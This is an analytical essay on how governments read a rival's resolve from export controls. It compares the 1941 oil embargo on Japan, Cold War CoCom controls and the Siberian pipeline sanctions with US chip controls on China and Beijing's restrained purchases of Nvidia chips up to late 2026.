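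Some Chinese experts describe AI as a contest with the United States. Gao Wen, who heads a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. He thought the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Others worry more about American ideas than about American power. *Red Lines* cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western models learn Western political values from their training data and could subtly influence their users.

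If China's leaders share that last fear, they have a reason unrelated to AGI to avoid depending on American AI. They would want good Chinese models for Chinese users even if they were sure the United States would never use its lead aggressively. American officials who saw the resulting investment as a bid for world dominance would misjudge its purpose. American reassurance about military uses of AI would not reduce that investment much.

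American terminology has recently become a source of confusion too. During Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the Trump administration began to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson says that Beijing respects the American wording. But a Chinese analyst who counted references to superintelligence in American documents would find a surge after that month, even if American aims had not changed. An analyst who ignored the new label might overlook a document in which American officials actually meant superintelligence.

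## Export controls and embargoes before AI

If a government cannot tell from a rival's documents how much the rival wants something, it can withhold that thing and watch what the rival does to get it. The rival can respond in five main ways. It can concede to the denying state's demands so that supplies resume. It can pay to replace the supply, by making the good itself or finding another seller. It can evade the ban through smugglers and false paperwork. It can retaliate by withholding something the denying state needs. Or it can fight, usually to seize another source.

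Denial is a risky test because the response depends on what each option would cost the rival, and the denying state has to guess those costs. Suppose that doing without the good would cost the rival 150, so it prefers any of the five responses to that (the numbers are invented):

| Cost to the rival | Good is easy to replace | Good is hard to replace or smuggle | Hard to replace or smuggle, and a larger demand |
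|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Replace the supply | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| Evade the ban | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Retaliate in kind | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Fight | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the good is easy to replace, the rival replaces it, and the denying state learns only that the good is worth at least 20 to the rival. If the good is hard to replace, the rival concedes, but it fights if the denying state then demands so much that the rival would lose 90 by conceding. A government that believed its rival would lose 140 by fighting would wrongly expect it to concede even then. It would have misjudged the rival's resolve, despite correctly judging how much the rival needed the good.

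### From scrap metal to oil

Japan invaded China in 1937 and could not finish the war. The United States opposed the invasion but did not want to go to war itself, so it restricted trade in steps. In 1938 the State Department asked American companies to stop selling aircraft to countries that bombed civilians. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end the trade treaty with Japan that prevented an embargo. According to the US government's wartime account, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, officials went no further because they thought an embargo on strategic goods carried a serious risk of war.

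The restrictions grew quickly after Germany defeated France in June 1940. That summer, Washington stopped selling Japan aviation fuel and most machine tools, and in September it banned exports of scrap iron and steel. Over the next few months it added iron ore, finished steel, copper, nickel and other metals. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, notes that the scrap ban forced Japan to use up its stockpiles and run its steel industry well below capacity.

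In restricting exports to Japan, Washington left oil until last. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source large enough was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina, from which they could attack the Indies. On 24 July President Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that he had let the oil flow for two years because cutting it off would have given Japan a reason or a pretext to seize the Indies (Welles 1941, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*). He said he would try to have other powers treat Indochina as neutral, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew.

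The next day, the Roosevelt administration's *Order Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets in the United States* (1941) put all trade with Japan under government control. Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil sales. He told a cabinet colleague that the freeze was a noose around Japan's neck, which he would "jerk now and then". But the officials who issued the permits, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury, refused every Japanese application. When Roosevelt returned from meeting Winston Churchill in August, he found that oil exports had stopped, and he let the decision stand. Record thinks he may have feared that a reversal would look like a retreat, or come to see a Japanese advance as inevitable.

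American officials disagreed about what Japan would do. Acheson held that no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. On the day of the freeze, Miles (1941), the acting head of army intelligence, advised in *Sanctions against Japan* that effective sanctions would not push Japan into any aggression it was not already planning, nor lead it to declare war. Officials had long feared that an oil embargo would send Japan into the Indies, but Bacon, in *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, reasoned that a prompt move there looked less likely because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June had exposed Japan to attack from all sides. Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, advised against the freeze.

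### How Japan decided

The freeze surprised Tokyo. Japan had 18 to 24 months of oil at normal rates of use, and less if it went to war. Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for about a year and a half. He first advised dropping Japan's alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the United States, as Washington might have hoped. The army disagreed. In a September speech held by JACAR, an archive of official Japanese records, the war minister told students to economise because fuel was short.

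In late 1941 Japan's navy had 70 percent of the tonnage of the American fleet. As their oil ran down, the Japanese also expected American shipbuilding to reduce that share to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, so waiting would worsen the odds of an attack.

Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, which is based on Japanese records, describes the deadlines that followed. On 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to get ready for war if talks with Washington showed no promise by early October. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to yield temporarily over China, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused. Konoe resigned on 16 October and Tojo replaced him. In November, the new government gave its diplomats until the 25th, then extended the deadline to the 29th.

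Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina and to abandon the German alliance. On 20 November Japan made a narrower offer, to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States supplied oil, restored trade and stayed out of Japan's dealings with China. American officials drafted a temporary compromise, which Stark and the army's planners supported because they needed time to prepare. Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought Japan was unlikely to accept it and worried that it would hurt Chinese morale. Roosevelt agreed, and the American reply of 26 November left the compromise out. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor sailed the same day.

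At the end of November, Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on without American trade and without war. Tojo replied that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". Japan's leaders voted unanimously for war on 1 December and attacked on the 7th. They meant to seize south-east Asia, fortify the islands around it, and make Americans prefer a settlement to a long war with heavy losses. They had no plan to conquer the United States.

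### Whether Washington misjudged Tokyo

The best evidence of a misjudgement is that the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had warned against it. His cable of 3 November 1941, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, called the idea that drastic economic measures would probably avert war "uncertain and dangerous". He wrote that Japan might risk "national hara-kiri" rather than yield to foreign pressure, and that American standards of logic were no guide to what it would do. Grew had himself recommended a firmer policy in 1940 and thought it had since brought Japan to the point of seeking conciliation, but he doubted that still more pressure would work the same way.

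Grew continued to believe that Washington had missed what he saw. ADST's *Pearl Harbor a Postscript* (2013) recounts that he ended the account in his memoir with a sentence by the historian Herbert Feis, who conceded that officials may have been too disbelieving to see it. Grew admitted that he had taken the sentence out of context.

Several historians cited by Record blame the embargo directly. Bruce Russett held that Japan would not have attacked without it. John Toland thought the United States' mistake was to insist on the liberation of China, which it had never intended to fight for.

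The opposing view starts with a decision Japan's leaders made on 2 July 1941, before the freeze, to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America. The navy had been studying an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. Record himself thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, because Japan wanted an empire that the United States would not accept. On this view, Miles was right that sanctions would not cause Japanese aggression, and an embargo at least denied fuel to a future enemy.

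But in the July decision, Japan's leaders accepted a risk of war without choosing war. After the freeze, Nagano advised a settlement and Konoe tried to keep negotiations going, so some of them were still looking for a way to avoid war. Japan would probably have tried to take the Indies at some point. The loss of oil determined the timing, and the American demands over China ruled out the concession that Konoe was prepared to consider.

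Acheson correctly judged how badly Japan needed oil and who would win a war, but he misjudged what Japan's leaders would risk rather than give way. He compared war with peace, while they compared it with a slow economic collapse or the loss of their empire. Nagano told the imperial conference in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that it should therefore fight.

Japan both overestimated and underestimated American resolve. Its navy was sure that the United States would fight if Japan attacked only British and Dutch territory, so it saw no point in sparing American bases. Morton thinks the United States might have stayed out. In a Gallup poll reported in February 1941, only 39 percent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of the Indies and Singapore. A few days before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt privately promised the British ambassador that America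 would fight, but he would have needed Congress to declare war. Japan's leaders then underestimated American resolve by expecting Americans to tire of a war that had begun with an attack on their own fleet.

### CoCom and the quiet propellers

The Western allies denied technology to the Soviet Union for more than four decades without provoking a war. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that the allies had decided they could not match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and weapons, and would rely on better technology instead. They therefore had to keep the Soviet Union from getting militarily useful goods, including many with civilian uses.

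Western states coordinated their export controls through an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949. Mastanduno, a political scientist who studied the committee, lists its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes CoCom's lists of embargoed items and the exceptions it approved, including some for computers. The members abolished CoCom on 31 March 1994, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*, and in 1996 set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a wider membership.

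CoCom made no particular demand of Moscow, so there was nothing to concede. The Soviet Union could develop the technology itself or get it illegally, and in the best-known case it evaded the ban. It wanted smoother propellers to make its submarines quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes how a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB intelligence agency bought four computer-controlled milling machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, for $17.4 million in April 1981. Each was two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Japan's trade ministry was told that they were a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, for a civilian plant. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Toshiba Machine worked with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, to disguise them.

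The sale was part of a wider trade. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. When the affair became public, American anger fell mainly on Toshiba, a company from an allied country, and members of Congress proposed banning its products from the United States for two to five years (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

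How much the machines helped is uncertain. American defence officials first said the machines had let the Soviet Union make quieter propellers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that officials later gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment.

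The price Moscow paid for Toshiba Machine's propeller-making machines is a poor guide to how much it valued them. A buyer evading a ban only has to pay enough to tempt a seller, which may be far less than the goods are worth to the buyer. Toshiba Machine wanted a $17 million contract, and Moscow might have paid many times more. What a state chooses to smuggle is better evidence. The elaborate deception used to get these machines suggests that Soviet planners cared about quiet submarines.

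### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to sell Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration objected, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), because allies dependent on Soviet gas would be vulnerable to a threat to cut it off. The gas would also earn Moscow foreign currency to buy Western technology, perhaps as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. Washington proposed American coal as an alternative, but the Europeans went ahead with the pipeline.

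In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The most important items were General Electric parts for the turbines at its 41 compressor stations. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, including those with contracts already signed. In an oral history published by ADST, an American energy official recalled a "huge and bloody" argument inside the administration before the decision and a huge reaction from the allies after it. European governments defied the order. Hansard (1982) shows that Reagan had decided to lift the sanctions by 19 November, when a British member of parliament asked about them.

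The administration had misjudged its allies. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), West Europeans saw Soviet gas as a fairly cheap substitute for unreliable Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders as relief from unemployment. They also expected trade to make the Soviet Union behave more responsibly, so they saw the dependence that worried Washington as partly a benefit. The Spectator (1982) put the British stake at 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts, and said West Germany, Italy and France had far more to lose. Buying American coal instead of Soviet gas would not have replaced the equipment orders.

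The United States had also shown that it would accept little economic cost for the same cause. Reagan had kept a campaign promise by lifting an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, argues that this reluctance destroyed the credibility of the pipeline sanctions. The allies had good reason to ask why European workers should give up contracts while American farmers could still sell grain to the Soviets.

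A ban that needs several suppliers fails if any one of them refuses to take part, so a government can judge the rival's stake correctly and still see the ban fail because it misjudged one ally's stake.

Washington also misjudged how the sanctions would affect the value Moscow placed on the pipeline. The CIA's analysts concluded that the sanctions had made finishing it a matter of national prestige and given the Soviet Union a chance to divide the Western alliance. An American intelligence estimate described by RFE/RL found that Moscow had used the issue to set Western Europe against the United States. A project worth a few billion dollars a year had also become a test of whether Washington could stop it, and the sanctions gave Moscow a political reason to pay more for it.

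### When denial leads to war

Four conditions separate Japan in 1941 from the Cold War cases:

| | Japan and oil, 1941 | Soviet Union under CoCom | Soviet Union and the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the denying states | Most of its oil | Certain advanced equipment | American turbine parts |
| Substitutes | The Dutch East Indies, by force | Its own industry, or smuggling | European suppliers |
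| Closing window | Oil for two years at most, and a shrinking share of naval strength | None comparable | None; a delay was tolerable |
| Demand | Leave China and Indochina, and drop an alliance | None in particular | Relax martial law in Poland |

The comparison across countries is weak evidence because there are few cases and because the Soviet Union, unlike Japan, faced an opponent with nuclear weapons. That gave it a strong reason not to fight over turbines or milling machines, regardless of the four conditions.

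When Washington cut off aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940, Japan was fighting the same war in China as it would be in 1941. It protested, ran down its stocks and pressed the Dutch for oil concessions, but did not attack. The 1941 oil embargo differed because Japan had only months to find a substitute and could get one only by conquest. Events in Europe also changed between 1940 and 1941, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a state's response to a partial embargo is a poor guide to its response to a total one. American officials who had watched Japan put up with the scrap ban could easily have underestimated how it would respond to losing oil.

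Japan's response to the oil embargo depended on American demands as well as on the shortage. In November 1941 Japan was willing to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in exchange for oil, though it also wanted a free hand in China. A state that depends heavily on a supplier may concede a good deal to restore the supply, but its leaders may refuse to concede anything if they see no limit to the demands. Japanese officials told the emperor that if they gave up part of their policy, the United States would only ask for more. This is the commitment problem described in preventive-war theory, since fear of future demands made a present bargain look worthless.

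In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland builds a general theory on such fears about the future. Liberals argue that trade prevents war by making it expensive, while realists argue that dependence makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Copeland holds that either can be right, depending on a state's "expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted by H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians). A dependent state that expects trade to continue has much to lose by fighting, but one that expects to be cut off may prefer to fight while it still can.

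Suppose trade with a rival is worth 10 a year over ten years, and seizing the same resources by war would be worth 50 after its costs. If each year's trade has a 95 percent chance of continuing into the next, peace is worth about 80. If the chance is 70 percent, peace is worth about 32, and war looks better. First-year trade is 10 in both cases, so an analyst looking only at current trade would see no difference. By the same reasoning, a government deciding how to respond to controls on AI chips would care about next year's licences as well as this year's.

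Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that theories like Copeland's do not explain how expectations about trade arise from objective features of the international system, which limits how far the theories can be tested. If going to war is the only evidence that a state expected a cut-off, the theory can be made to fit any war afterwards but cannot predict one. This is less of a problem in the Japanese case because minutes survive from before the attack in which Tojo and others predicted when the oil would run out. A government judging a current rival has no such minutes, so it must estimate what the rival expects as well as what it wants.

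## Chip controls and AI spending since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of its best AI chips to China, relaxed the ban and then tightened it again. Each change made both governments choose between AI and other things they wanted, such as export earnings, independence from foreign suppliers or calm trade relations. These choices are better evidence than speeches of how much each government would give up for AI. But tariffs, new AI models and domestic politics were changing too, so it is often hard to tell what a government was reacting to.

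### From the first ban to the H20

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible. On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. The aim since then has been to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington expected the controls to work because China could neither buy such chips elsewhere nor soon make them itself.

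Beijing gave up little in its first responses to the American chip ban. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the American company Micron's memory chips in May 2023. From August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. These responses are a poor guide to how much Beijing would give up for AI chips now, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the ban and governments took months to understand what it meant. An American official could have concluded from them that China did not much mind losing the chips.

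Chinese companies reacted more strongly to the ban. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, made slower versions that the ban did not cover, and Chinese internet companies ordered about $5 billion worth of them in 2023. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those versions too, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. On 2 December 2024 Washington also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted about 140 more Chinese companies. The next day, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This cost China more than its earlier responses because Chinese producers lost American customers, but Beijing could reverse it at any time.

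In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20 too. The chip was good at inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or do tasks. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay critical of the controls, American officials saw inference chips as the last choke point because reasoning models and AI agents need so many of them.

Beijing's strongest countermeasure came in the same month, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Beijing announced the licences on 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and before Washington told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20. So although the Cairo Review counts China's mineral restrictions as retaliation for American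 controls, these licences are better evidence of what Beijing would do to resist tariffs than of how much it wanted chips.

The shortage of rare earths stopped production at some carmakers. In the trade talks that followed, Washington dropped the H20 ban, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the chip in bargaining. The decision suggests a limit to the economic harm the Trump administration would accept to hold back Chinese AI. It was willing to restrict chips when the losses fell mainly on Nvidia, but it lifted the ban when American factories were at risk.

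### Chips that China could buy but mostly didn't

When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He assumed China would buy them. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid it. In September the regulator told the largest companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had designed for them.

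That autumn the two governments nearly returned to a trade war. At the end of September, Washington extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, Beijing widened its rare-earth controls to more elements and to goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long applied its semiconductor controls abroad in a similar way. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and both sides suspended their new measures for a year. China's April 2025 licensing system for seven rare earths stayed in force.

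In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese company could match it. By May 2026, Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Beijing then became the main obstacle to sales. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

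Beijing did relent a little in July, when officials told leading companies they could apply to buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, which Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) puts at less than half of what the companies had requested. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

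By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington had already licensed the chips for export, so Beijing was causing its own companies' shortage by withholding import approval.

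### What the refusals mean

One explanation is that Beijing does not value speed in AI very highly. A government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful chips across the border from Shenzhen while its laboratories bid up the price of the few that got through. This is some of the strongest evidence against a Chinese sprint, because the shortage hurts the companies that would have to run it. But Beijing did let some chips in, and it favoured training, the work that matters most for better models. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while keeping self-sufficiency first.

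A high value on independence would produce the same behaviour, even in a government that badly wants AI leadership. Suppose American chips give a country 100 units of computing power a year for as long as it can buy them. If Washington cuts it off, it gets only 30 a year, because domestic chipmakers have had too few customers to improve. A country that buys only domestic chips gets 40 units in the first year and 10 more each year after that. The table shows the expected total (the numbers are invented):

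| | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy American, with a 90 percent chance each year that supply continues | 193 | 437 |
| Buy American, with a 50 percent chance each year that supply continues | 165 | 286 |
| Buy domestic | 90 | 300 |

A government that looks five years ahead, and sees at most an even chance that Washington will keep allowing chip sales, gets more computing power by refusing American chips. A government that expects the decisive breakthrough within two years should buy them, however little it trusts Washington. Beijing's refusals are therefore better evidence that it expects a long contest than that it is indifferent to AI. They also suggest that it had learned from three years of changing American rules not to count on supplies.

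Real policy can mix the two. The Information, cited by AsiaOne, reported that Beijing wanted companies to use American chips for training and Chinese ones for inference. This would give laboratories some of the best chips while guaranteeing domestic chipmakers a large market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American licence allowed it up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A company could then use those chips in foreign data centres without weakening demand for Chinese ones at home.

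The refusals could also be a bargaining tactic. A buyer who looks eager gets worse terms, and Lutnick's remark gave Beijing a reason to show that it was not addicted. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) connects the limited purchases to the balance between American leverage and Chinese self-reliance. China did receive a better offer after it turned down the H20, though Nvidia's lobbying in Washington may explain that just as well. But if Beijing had refused only to get better terms, it should have bought the H200 freely once it was available, and it rationed the chip for most of a year. It could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a desire for independence explains the whole record more simply.

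Whichever motive dominates, American officials who expected chip sales to create dependence misjudged what Beijing wanted. They had good evidence that Chinese companies would pay almost any price for the chips, and they treated it as evidence of the government's aims.

The companies have kept looking for chips that both governments will allow. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price. The orders may not be filled, and Beijing could still block the imports.

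### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that threatened Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. From 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced American chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's published specifications that is about 760 H200s, so any data centre that could train a competitive model would exceed it.

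Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exemptions for American companies there. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration created in its last weeks and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

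The bureau said in its announcement that the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

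The rule was partly a reaction to a scandal at home, so a Chinese official would have trouble working out from it how much the United States values AI leadership. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the affair surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose links to a customer had come under scrutiny because American intelligence suspected the customer's boss of spying for China. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang and reinstated him 11 days later. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes the board as having "received input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed the customer's boss was a spy.

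Within a few weeks, the administration had restricted Nvidia's foreign customers and helped to restore its chief executive. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it knowingly protects loopholes that China exploits. Their complaint implies that the American government is willing to give up less for AI leadership than its rhetoric suggests. Different parts of the government may instead value AI leadership differently. In its announcement, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an unusual thing for a department to say about its own regulation.

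Beijing reacted with stronger words than actions. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, but kept a separate ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It had extended the rare-earth suspension to 10 January a week before the US rule, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported, so only the decision on gallium and the other metals can be a response to the rule.

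Despite this restraint, Beijing may still value the overseas computing power it could lose. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and were due to meet again in December. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best option. Retaliating might have strengthened the officials who wrote the rule. Beijing also shortened its suspensions from a year to about two months, so it can threaten to end them several times in 2027.

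Both sides expect more disputes over chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the issues the summit left open. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats in the new Congress would press for stricter controls in January. If Beijing retaliated then, Washington might conclude that Beijing had suddenly come to value AI more, when it actually had less reason to wait.

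### What each side spends

Analysts usually quantify a country's commitment to AI by its spending, and the American figures are much larger than China's. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, and they have raised their plans since. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that all of China's AI investment that year, public and private, would total $84 billion to $98 billion.

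| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $410 billion | 2025 |
| The same four companies | At least $650 billion | 2026 plans |
| All Chinese AI investment, public and private | $84–98 billion | 2025 forecast |
| Alibaba | $53 billion | Three years from 2025 |
| ByteDance | About $23 billion | 2026 plan |
| China's third national chip fund | About $47 billion | Several years from 2024 |
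| China's national AI fund | About $8 billion | Several years from 2025 |

The rows overlap, since Alibaba's spending is part of the Chinese total, and the American companies' figures include warehouses and other spending largely unrelated to AI. Correcting for these problems would not close the gap.

Bank of America's analysts expected the Chinese state to supply about $56 billion of China's 2025 AI spending, more than half the total, while American companies paid for nearly all of the spending in the United States. Hawks in either country could correctly say that the other was spending more, since total American AI spending was over four times China's but Beijing was putting in far more public money than Washington. Neither comparison measures how much either government would give up to be ahead.

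Part of the gap exists because the American economy is more than 50 percent larger than China's at market exchange rates. The four companies' spending in 2025 was about 1.3 percent of American output, compared with a little under 0.5 percent for China. Measured as a share of output, the ratio falls from more than four to one to just under three to one.

Prices distort the comparison too. Ten H200 servers would have cost a Chinese company about 20 million yuan in late 2025 and about 60 million a year later, going by the unofficial prices that AsiaOne reports. Buying them at the later price would have tripled the company's spending without adding computing power. Shortages, by contrast, reduce spending, because a company cannot buy chips that nobody will sell it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.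 American controls can therefore make Chinese spending rise or fall without changing how much anyone in China values AI.

Expected profit has the most influence on AI spending. American technology companies spend on data centres because they expect customers to rent them and fear losing those customers to each other. Most of this spending would probably continue if China had no AI industry. Chinese companies earn less from selling software, so a given data centre brings in less money and they build fewer of them. Analysts can still learn something about how much a state values AI leadership from how its spending changes after an event. If Beijing doubled its funds for frontier laboratories soon after an American breakthrough, while prices and sales stayed level, wealth and profit would not explain the increase.

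### What the Chinese armed forces buy

Military contracts avoid some of these problems because armies buy things to use, not to earn a return. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) presents research on China's push to bring AI into its armed forces. For one study, CSET's researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned defence groups still led, but newer private suppliers and civilian universities had also become important. In another study, they read thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years and found that the armed forces wanted AI for command, surveillance and targeting.

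These purchases show broad demand for AI that helps with particular military jobs. They do not show demand for AGI, and an army that expected AGI within a year or two would have less reason to order thousands of narrower tools. Counting notices is a crude measure, though, because it gives a small software contract the same weight as a large one, and the most sensitive purchases are probably never made public.

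The Cairo Review argues that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to its military and that American fears about civilian firms serving the army are largely misplaced. The contracts CSET studied weaken the claim about civilian firms, since such firms clearly do supply the army. The claim about leading AI companies is harder to test because they give their models away. Some Chinese military tenders in 2025 named DeepSeek's models, but the army could download those without DeepSeek's help.

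CSET also surveyed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI in war. China's leaders expect AI to be central to future wars, but many of the country's defence experts doubted that China could soon overcome the technical obstacles. An American who read only the leaders' speeches would overestimate how confident the armed forces are, and perhaps how ready Beijing is to rely on AI in a fight.

### Whether the controls made China want the lead more

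Critics think the chip controls helped create the rival they were meant to hold back. An essay in the Cairo Review traces the controls to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. American officials acted on that belief, and Chinese officials now know they hold it. The essay argues that this has created a self-fulfilling prophecy in which each side fears being second. It adds that American laboratories are becoming more secretive, which makes it harder for other governments to judge how close anyone is to AGI.

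Defenders of the controls reply that China had been working towards the same goals for years. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published its national AI plan in 2017. They argue that the controls only made an existing programme slower and more expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, which implies the controls were working.

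The chip funds support both sides to some extent. The first raised about 139 billion yuan, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion in May 2024. China was already committed to making its own chips before the 2022 controls. But the second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third, raised after the controls, was 69 percent larger than the second. This fits the idea that the controls added some urgency. Earlier American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei may have had a similar effect on the 2019 fund.

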